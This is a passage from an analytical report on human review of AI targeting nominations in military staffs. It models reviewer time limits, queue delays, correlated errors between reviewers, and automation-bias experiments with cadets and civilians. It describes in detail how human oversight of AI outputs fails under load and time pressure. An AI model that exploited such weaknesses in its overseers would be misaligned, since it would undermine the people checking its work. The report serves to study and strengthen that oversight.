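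Naito (2026) writes this limit in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V × L is 2,000 hours and C is 160 hours. The staff can therefore review 8% of the nominations properly, give all of them 8% of the time they need, or choose something in between.

Everyone who handles a nomination has to share the 9.6 minutes. If an analyst, a vetter, a targeting officer and a lawyer split the time equally, each gets 2.4 minutes. A single commander who must approve all 1,000 nominations in eight hours has 29 seconds for each, and hiring more analysts doesn't change that. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) makes the same point about offices, where the limit is usually the attention of a few senior reviewers, not total headcount.

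Hiring may not keep up for long in any field where the work grows at a compound rate. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs only 2.6 years of growth. But he limits this argument to fields such as patents and court filings, where anybody can submit as much as they like. A targeting staff is mostly in a different position, because its commander can raise the threshold at which the software flags a building or ask for fewer nominations. In deliberate targeting, a commander who lets 1,000 nominations a day reach 20 reviewers is therefore choosing how much time they have for each one.

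### Why a busy staff shortens its reviews

A staff can have enough hours on average and still fall behind, because nominations arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The basic queue formula gives the average time from a nomination's arrival to the end of its review:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If the staff can complete six reviews an hour and five nominations arrive each hour, the average time from nomination to completed review is one hour. If arrivals rise 18%, to 5.9 an hour, the average rises to ten hours. At six arrivals an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit.

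This is a special case of the formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, in which the wait before a review begins depends on how full the schedule is, how long an average review takes and how much review times vary. Variation matters because one difficult case delays every case behind it. In their main example, handling a task by hand takes an hour on average. Checking and correcting an AI's draft takes 51 minutes on average, but the time varies much more because a few errors get past the check and need long repairs later. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when the staff is close to overload. This result applies only partly to targeting, because a lawyer may send a bad folder back for more work, but an error that nobody catches leads to a strike rather than a repair.

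A targeting staff can't let nominations wait ten hours if the aircraft leave in three or the truck is about to move. The easiest remedy is to review faster. When 5.9 nominations arrive an hour, the staff can cut the average delay from ten hours to one by completing 6.9 reviews an hour. That means shortening each review from 10 minutes to 8.7, a difference of 78 seconds that probably nobody would notice in any one review. If arrivals then rise to ten an hour, keeping the average delay at one hour requires reviews of about five and a half minutes.

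Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased can behave this way. Their model reviewer weighs the cost of delaying other work against the loss from a missed error, and checks only the items whose risk of being wrong exceeds a threshold. In one worked example, risky items become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then approves without checking an item that has a 30% chance of being wrong. The threshold falls as the loss from a missed error rises, so in targeting it would depend on how heavily the staff weighs dead civilians against a late strike. An organisation can also keep reviewers from having to make this trade-off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the system, pausing low-priority work or adding people when the queue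 exceeds it.

Patent examination provides field evidence that reviewers are more lenient when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed US examiners through promotions that reduced the hours they had for each application. For applications in artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 as an examiner rises through the grades. When their time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points.

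A patent examiner who can't give a reason for refusing a patent must grant it, so a shortage of time favours the applicant. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to presume that a building is protected, so a shortage of time should count against a strike. But in practice, a reviewer who objects to a finished target folder probably has to give a reason, and may not find one in a hurry.

### How many wrong targets get through

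Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of good nominations that they reject by mistake. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The formula divides the number of wrong nominations that pass by the total number that pass. The table applies it to 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

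| Kind of review | Errors caught (c) | Good nominations rejected (f) | Approved | Wrong among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Rejecting a quarter at random | 25% | 25% | 750 | 75 (10%) |
| Quick | 50% | 5% | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
| Quick but more suspicious | 90% | 36% | 586 | 10 (1.7%) |
| Better informed | 90% | 5% | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |

Rejecting targets at random reduces the number of strikes but leaves the same proportion of them wrong, so a high rejection rate is weak evidence of good review.

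Signal detection theory, a standard psychological account of how people pick out signals from noise, can describe the difference between the two bottom rows. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to separate a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well the reviewer can tell errors from good outputs, from response bias, meaning how readily the reviewer reports an error on given evidence. In the simplest version, the warning signs in good and wrong nominations form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer objects whenever the signs pass some threshold. The quick reviewer's results put the centres of the curves about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If that reviewer lowered the threshold enough to catch 90% of the errors, they would also reject 36% of the good nominations. To catch 90% while still rejecting only 5% of the good nominations,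 the reviewer would need the centres to be 2.9 standard deviations apart.

A commander can make reviewers more suspicious with a single order, but in this example that would mean losing about 280 good targets. Raising their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good targets from bad ones, takes better information, more time or more skill. Commanders who want more strikes have little reason to order more suspicion, and may well push reviewers to object less.

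In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective if they meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility (power, knowledge and self-control) and also intend to reduce the risk. Time pressure, they argue, can leave overseers without the knowledge and, in extreme cases where they have only a split second to override an output, without the power as well. On this account, a reviewer who can't learn enough in 9.6 minutes isn't fully responsible for the approval, even with complete authority to refuse it. How much knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and they don't put a number on it. For targeting, somebody would have to measure how *c* changes as reviews get shorter. Experiments on machine advice have measured *c* for other tasks.

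Percentages also don't show the effect of volume. If a staff receives 100 nominations with the same 10% error rate and catches 90% of the errors, one wrong target gets through. If it receives 1,000 nominations with that error rate and catches half of the errors, 50 wrong targets get through.

The quality of the nominations can matter as much as the quality of the review. In the earlier example of software that flags warehouses, 49 of 67 flags were wrong. A reviewer who caught 90% of those errors and rejected 5% of the real stores would still approve about five wrong warehouses and 17 right ones, so more than a fifth of the strikes would hit the wrong place. If only 2% of nominations were wrong, even the quick reviewer would leave just 1.1% of approved targets wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such improvements as a separate layer of oversight, in which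 developers monitor a system over many cases and retrain it. According to Naito, however, people check less when errors are rare and miss more of the ones that remain. Better software may therefore lead to worse review, although in this example the result would still be an improvement.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss half the errors, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the errors get past both. This is the usual argument for several layers of review, and it depends on that independence.

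*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for how often two reviewers miss the same error. If each misses a share *p* of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p). When *p* is 50%, both miss 25% of the errors if ρ is 0, 37.5% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. The paper also uses a rule from survey sampling, under which *n* reviewers are equivalent to about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers signing a target folder are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers, and no number of reviewers would be equivalent to more than two.

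In targeting, the most obvious cause of correlation between reviewers' errors is that they read the same folder. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong nominations look sound in the folder, because the analyst misread the building or an old map shows a depot where there is now a clinic. Each person who reads only the folder catches half of the other 60 errors and none of these 40. One reader misses 70 errors, two miss 55, and five miss 42. If the second person instead looks at fresh imagery and independently catches half of all the errors, the two miss 35, fewer than five readers of the same folder would.

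Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Their standard method for estimating human error assigns one of five levels of dependence between two actions. If an operator would normally fail at an action half the time, the method puts the chance of failure after failing at the preceding action at 50%, 52.5%, 57%, 75% or 100%, depending on the level. The method's inventors assumed these levels without data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to estimate dependence from students operating a simulated reactor, and found values from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. The two pairs at 100% involved the same kind of task, on the same part of the screen and the same page of the procedure. Each estimate relies on only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions, so the exact values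 are unreliable.

Better numbers come from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists often read the same image. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers, the second readers added 82, and another 162 came to light before the next screening. The first readers therefore found about 71% of the cancers, but the second readers found only about a third of those the first had missed. If both were equally skilled, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between their misses. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the image. The second readers also raised the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

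These radiologists couldn't influence each other, so much of the correlation presumably came from the images. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the lesions radiologists find hard are also hard for AI. The same may be true of targeting software and the people who check it, since a bus that a classifier mistakes for a missile launcher may also look like one to a tired analyst.

A second reviewer who can see the first opinion tends to catch less. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, readers who don't know the first opinion detect more cancers than those who do, though they also recall more women for further tests. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched hospital nurses give medicines to children and found that they nearly always carried out the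 required double-check but rarely did so independently. When the first nurse had primed the second, the double-check reduced errors no more than a single check did. It still took 6.4 minutes on average, two-thirds of the time the illustrative staff has for an entire target. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list heavy workload and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses skip the check. A vetter who reads the analyst's conclusion before looking at the image is in much the same position as the primed nurse.

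### Differences in difficulty and time saved by AI

Review time can vary around the 9.6-minute average, since a tank in an open field needs less checking than an apartment block. If 900 of the 1,000 nominations are easy and take four minutes each, the staff spends 60 hours on them and has 100 hours left, or an hour for each of the 100 hard ones. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that selects the cases most in need of review. But whether people or software do the sorting, a clinic misclassified as easy gets only four minutes. If the sorting relies on the same imagery and labels as the nomination, it will tend to misjudge the same buildings.

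AI can also save review time by finding old images, comparing coordinates with the no-strike list, or pointing out where two reports disagree. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated similar help for American food-assistance payments. With an AI that detected relatively few errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 met it when they also continued ordinary review of the unflagged cases. Reviewers can therefore catch some of what the software misses if they still have time to check cases it didn't flag.

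Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI helps an overloaded staff only if it reduces the total human time per case, including checking and corrections. Suppose the same 20 reviewers, who have 160 hours a day between them, receive 100 nominations a day and need two hours for each. They are 40 hours short. If software halves the human time for a nomination, they can just cover the work by using it on 40 of the 100, and using it on more leaves time to spare. But if the software also raises the number of nominations to 1,000 a day, even one-hour reviews would take 1,000 hours, and the reviewers are back to 9.6 minutes for each nomination.

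## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

The calculations above depend on *c*, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. Researchers can estimate something close to it by giving people a task with advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The study closest to targeting, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

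### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using a guide to three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They began with five untimed practice rounds and were told after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. The first five of these still showed enough to work out the right answer, while the last five hid one of the three features completely.

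In most rounds, the cadet then received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice was right. The cadet could keep or change the first answer.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries that used the same task. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as automation bias if someone switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one. They looked only at the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. On this measure, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. But the paper also gives 8.3% and 18.2% for what sounds like the same measure. The table shows how the two pairs of figures can be reconciled. Its estimates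 assume that the AI was wrong in exactly half the rounds, and that people's first answers were right as often as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public).

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
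| Switches as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same share after the paper's statistical adjustments | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with a right first answer and wrong advice (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Switches as a share of those rounds (estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% include rounds in which the AI was right, so they depend on how often the researchers had the AI give wrong advice. If it had been wrong in a tenth of rounds, the cadets' figure would have been about 0.8%, even if they had behaved the same way. The 8.3% and 18.2% are the better figures to quote because they include only rounds with wrong advice and are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and attitudes to it. However, the cadets' 8.3% is based on only about 20 mistakes and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

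These figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already wrong and agreed with the AI's. When a cadet's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, cadets seem to have given up the right answer about one time in ten.

For targeting, the most important measure is how often the person ends up with the right answer. On the same assumptions, cadets did so in about 179 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 69%. This is the study's nearest equivalent to *c*, but the figure is probably too high because the practice rounds had no time limit. Most of the cadets' failures would then have been their own mistakes, which the AI's advice confirmed. An armed force that worries only about officers deferring to software could overlook these mistakes.

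The practice scores also make the comparison with the public less favorable to the cadets. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 50%, and the public scored 52%. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice from a system they believe has been tested, and they lost almost no accuracy by switching because the advice was no worse than their own guesses. The cadets could do the task, so they had a reason to trust themselves. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

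### How the study counted rejected advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds and members of the public did in 45.1%. They conclude that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They also conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't reduce their reluctance to take good advice.

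The counts don't support this. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of the 516 rounds, but the AI was right in only about 258 rounds. If all 229 were rejections of good advice, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of it. But a cadet could reject good advice only after giving a wrong first answer. At the practice rate of 77% right, the cadets would have had that chance in about 59 rounds. Most of the 229 must be rounds in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

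Kahn and colleagues coded any failure to switch after correct advice as aversion. Under that rule, a person who never changed an answer would score about 50% for aversion and zero for automation bias, even if every first answer was right. Cadets and civilians both changed their answers fairly rarely, so both groups would score a little under 50%. The similarity of their scores is therefore weak evidence of how either group feels about algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, but they still treat the result as a finding.

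A usable rate would divide the number of refusals by the number of rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Cadets' refusals can't have numbered much more than 59 in the 516 rounds, or 11%, and there may have been far fewer.

This is worth measuring properly, because rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* overrode a system that had correctly identified an airliner. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the navy has F/A-18 pilots leave catapult launches from aircraft carriers to the computer. They are told to keep their hands off the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The navy can learn from thousands of launches whether the computer does better than the pilot, but a targeting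 staff seldom has a comparable record for its software.

### What the comparison leaves open

West Point invited 529 cadets to take an online survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course, and 45% took part. The typical cadet finished in 12 minutes. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty outputs. The survey couldn't test that because the cadets weren't under those pressures; nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft, and nobody was waiting for their answers.

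The cadets, whose average age was about 23, stood in for officers with years of service. Experience might make officers better at spotting a bad nomination, or more used to accepting the system's output. The public answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter, since identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. Their argument holds for the first answer, but less obviously for the decision to believe an AI.

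Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better performance, but say they can't prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, because only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, not a person's background in AI or attitude to it. Cadets differ from young civilians in many other ways, including how seriously they take a test set by their own academy. To show that training made the difference, researchers would have to train randomly chosen cadets and compare them with the rest.

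The design also left out omission errors, in which people miss something because the software didn't flag it. Every question was about a particular aircraft, so the study couldn't test whether people would miss an unflagged ambulance beside a real missile launcher. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas operators often see the software's box and label as soon as they look at the image. Those operators have no earlier judgment of their own to compare with the software's, so automation bias in real targeting could well be higher than these figures.

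### The nine-country study

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to a public sample of 9,000 adults, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. They mainly wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with some background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. If that comparison holds, a short introductory course meant to make operators more careful with AI might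 instead make them trust it more.

But the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of the machine. The results therefore show who defers to AI, but not who defers too much. Few respondents were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

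The adviser's description also affected how people responded. People were most likely to change their answer for a human analyst with "extensive testing and training", but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred an AI to a human. The cadets, by contrast, responded mainly to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the description of their testing gave the cadets no good reason to trust one more than the other. An operator who receives a confident account of a system's testing, without error rates from the field, is in a similar position.

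Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of ordinary citizens by arguing that they had no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. The West Point study then found a large difference between the two groups. This makes it risky to apply results from the public to armed forces, and perhaps also from cadets to experienced targeting officers.

### When people can't check the advice

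People followed wrong advice far more often in two drone-strike simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Each participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said from memory which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could mean killing children.

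The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its advice was random and never learned whether their answers were correct.

In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

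Whether the robot was lifelike made little difference. In one version of the online experiment, an inert machine gave its answer in a text box, and participants still reversed theirs 65.1% of the time when it disagreed. Initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 66% among participants who kept their answer and 49% among those who reversed it. Participants were also somewhat less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

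These rates look very different from the cadets' one in ten, and some of the difference comes from who took part. Holbrook and colleagues tested no military personnel, and they stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. The tasks also differed in whether people could check the advice, which matters for review. Cadets with doubts in the easier aircraft rounds could look again at the wings and tail, while participants who doubted the robot in the drone simulation had only a fading memory of a symbol that had disappeared. That would fit the earlier argument that a reviewer needs information the software didn't supply. This is the most plausible explanation, but none of these studies confirmed it by running the same task with and without something to check.

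If this is right, a commander working from a one-line summary is in a worse position than the analyst who has the imagery, despite having more authority. The commander resembles the participant in the drone simulation, who has to decide whether to fire after the evidence has left the screen.

### Advice on how many civilians may die

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact, but the law also requires commanders to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a choice of that kind. Over three months, 62 US military cadets took part in simulated command-and-control exercises for a strategy course. An assistant helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

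At the end, each cadet was given a fictional war and chose among five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians surviving, with about 6 million deaths, to all the civilians dying and all the soldiers surviving, with about 4 million. After the cadets had chosen, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. The advice contained no new facts, but 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the median moved from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale, towards more civilian deaths. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them returning to their original answer.

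The robot and the human were about equally persuasive: 49% of cadets changed their answer after the robot's first recommendation and 48% after the human's. The groups were small, so the true difference could be as much as 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet received the same advice in the same order. No group went without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answer only because they were asked again. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, the study can show influence but not automation bias.

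The order in which a commander hears recommendations may also matter. Many of these cadets moved towards whichever recommendation they had heard last, whereas Dorsey worried that commanders would stick too closely to the software's first estimate of civilian harm. In a targeting staff, the last recommendation might come from the lawyer or from the software, and the doctrine on who must advise the commander doesn't specify which.

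People deferred to human advisers about as readily as to machines, both here and among the West Point cadets. Some of the apparent automation bias in these experiments may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion. If so, replacing the software with another analyst wouldn't remove it. But an analyst can't generate a thousand opinions a day, as software can, so deference to software does more damage.

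### Time pressure and rare errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described these problems in the 1990s, when they studied people who used automated aids in aviation. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored the instruments less well than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, which is the omission error that the West Point study couldn't measure. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

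Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, raised the same concern about military decision aids in the 2000s, particularly those used under time pressure. She also warned that a well-designed screen could act as a "moral buffer", making users feel less responsible for what they do through it. An operator might approve a correct target without feeling that the decision was theirs, so this danger is separate from the risk of error.

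The recent military experiments give only weak evidence on time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds raised the rate of switching by 3.5 percentage points for advice from an AI and 4.1 for advice from a human. But those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so nobody can tell which of these made people defer. The increase was also about the same for both kinds of adviser, which suggests that people who are unsure rely on whatever help is available. The finding that patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time is better evidence on the effect of time, although the examiners weren't reviewing a machine's recommendations.

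A difference between 10 seconds and 7 is also weak evidence about a target review that lasts ten minutes or two hours. People given 10 seconds run out of time to look, while people given ten minutes can look at the folder but may not have time to phone an analyst or request another drone pass. An experiment on targeting would need to vary time on that scale and record which checks people drop first.

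Some evidence supports Naito's point that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that people rarely find errors when they check such an aid.

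People may also overlook things in a visual search simply because they are rare, whether or not they trust a machine. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner. Reviewers checking nominations from good software similarly look for a few bad targets among many good ones.

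The AI in the aircraft study and the robot in the drone simulation were both unhelpful far more often than any system an armed force would knowingly buy. The cadets' AI was wrong half the time. Reviewers whose software is wrong in only 2% of nominations may well be less alert than those cadets. If the rarity of errors reduced *c* from 69% to 40%, 12 of the 20 errors in 1,000 nominations would get through, compared with six at the higher rate. That is still better than software that is wrong 10% of the time, which would let 31 errors through even with reviewers who catch 69%. But the software's error rate on a test range can't be used on its own to predict how many errors will get through review, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

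Feedback might keep reviewers alert, but its effects are mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes many experiments in which people learn after each decision whether they and the machine were right. They sensibly come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. But averaging one's own judgement with the machine's, the strategy in the paper's title, can mislead people who have information the machine lacks. Suppose an analyst has seen children at a building and puts the chance that it's a weapons store at 30%, while software with no data on the children puts it at 90%. The average is 60%, so a building that the analyst doubted now looks more likely than not to be a target. The analyst should give more weight to the sighting than averaging allows.

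Targeting staffs also get much less feedback than people in a laboratory, because overhead images show little after a strike. A reviewer can therefore approve bad targets for months without ever learning that they were bad.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys reach more senior people than experiments do, but they record opinions rather than decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services will draw their future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. The survey randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and results, to estimate each one's effect on trust.

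On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international or American regulation than under none. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most deaths. One officer wrote that for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", accuracy should be above 95%.

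These answers suggest that senior officers care about the right things. But the descriptions included the results of using the system, such as how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved, which an officer who must approve a strike doesn't know. An officer can easily distrust a system after learning that it has killed 200 civilians, but the survey can't show whether the same officer would notice the problem in a target folder beforehand. Lushenko also points out that the survey didn't reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

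Officers may also approve the use of systems that they say they distrust, which is the theme of an earlier article by Lushenko (2023) on AI-enhanced military technologies. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of working alongside AI in an imagined war with a near-equal opponent. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a discussion with Sparrow and Henschke for the Army War College, Lushenko attributes the gap between officers' trust and their support to military culture. He says senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because the leadership presents AI as decisive for keeping ahead of an adversary.

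The discussion also draws on *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), a survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. The paper casts doubt on the common assumption that young people training to be officers will readily trust AI. Lushenko says in the discussion that training can bring cadets to trust "minotaur warfare", in which an AI directs human soldiers, about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow cautions that the generation that grew up with computers may understand the technology better than their seniors, or may simply have stopped noticing its faults. Henschke distinguishes people's trust in a system from whether the system deserves it, and a survey of attitudes can measure only the trust.

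Participants in the aircraft experiment also answered questions about AI, so their attitudes can be compared directly with their behaviour. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an overall index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. A person's attitude to AI also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The two groups differed more on narrower questions. Among the public, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7.

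Tossell and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what the cadets wrote and what they did. Those with a robot assistant often questioned its moral standing, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But as a group, they changed their answers at the same rate as those with a human assistant.

Some evidence does link people's views of AI to whether they change their decisions. In the drone simulations, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed. But they gave those ratings after the task, so people who had deferred to the robot may have rated it highly to make sense of what they had done. In the nine-country study, attitudes to AI were also statistically related to switching, but the models that combined them with people's background in AI and other characteristics explained very little of who switched.

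Officers' survey answers can differ from their behaviour because survey questions are about AI in general, while an operator has to decide about one building, from a particular image, with other work waiting. An officer can sincerely say that humans must check every target and then approve the fortieth of the shift after a glance. Officers also have limited freedom to act on their distrust, since their superiors choose the system and set the pace. A minister therefore can't tell from officers' scepticism or enthusiasm in a survey whether they will catch errors.

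### A whole staff under command pressure

In all these experiments, each person decided alone, whereas a real nomination passes through several reviewers. That could make review better, since the lawyer might ask a question that nobody else did, or worse, if each person leaves the checking to the others. Kahn and colleagues also suggest that an organisation's standing procedures might call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed those procedures would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, but the fault would lie with the people who wrote the procedures. Kahn and colleagues propose testing this in team experiments.

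None of the studies included a commander who wanted more targets, either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, an experiment that didn't involve AI, hints at what that pressure could do. It compared officer cadets with civilians in a task where both could disobey an authority's orders. When cadets disobeyed, even to benefit somebody else, they showed a weaker sense of being the author of their action than civilians did. The measure was indirect, and a weaker sense of authorship doesn't necessarily mean refusing less often. But the result suggests that disobedience is harder for people whose profession trains them to follow orders, and a reviewer who rejects a commander's preferred target may face a mild form of the same difficulty.

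The studies were also short. Tossell and colleagues gave cadets an assistant for three months but measured their response to its moral advice only once, at the end. The other experiments lasted about ten decisions. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that the greater danger builds up over time. Drawing on Aristotle, they hold that people acquire practical judgement by exercising it, so commanders who repeatedly defer to AI under time pressure will lose the ability to judge without it, even if the AI is accurate. They offer no data for this argument, and testing it would require following the same officers for months or years and occasionally taking the software away.

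To test a whole staff, an experimenter would have to plant known errors among ordinary nominations, conceal from the reviewers which they were, and vary the number of targets the commander demanded. Reliably distinguishing a staff that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 70% would take about 90 errors under each condition. If 2% of nominations are wrong, that means 4,500 nominations per condition. At two hours of reviewer time each, the 20-person staff from the earlier calculations would need 56 days to review them. Planting errors at a higher rate would shorten the test, but it would then measure how well reviewers catch common errors, which existing experiments already do.

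## Investigations of earlier military misidentifications and air strikes

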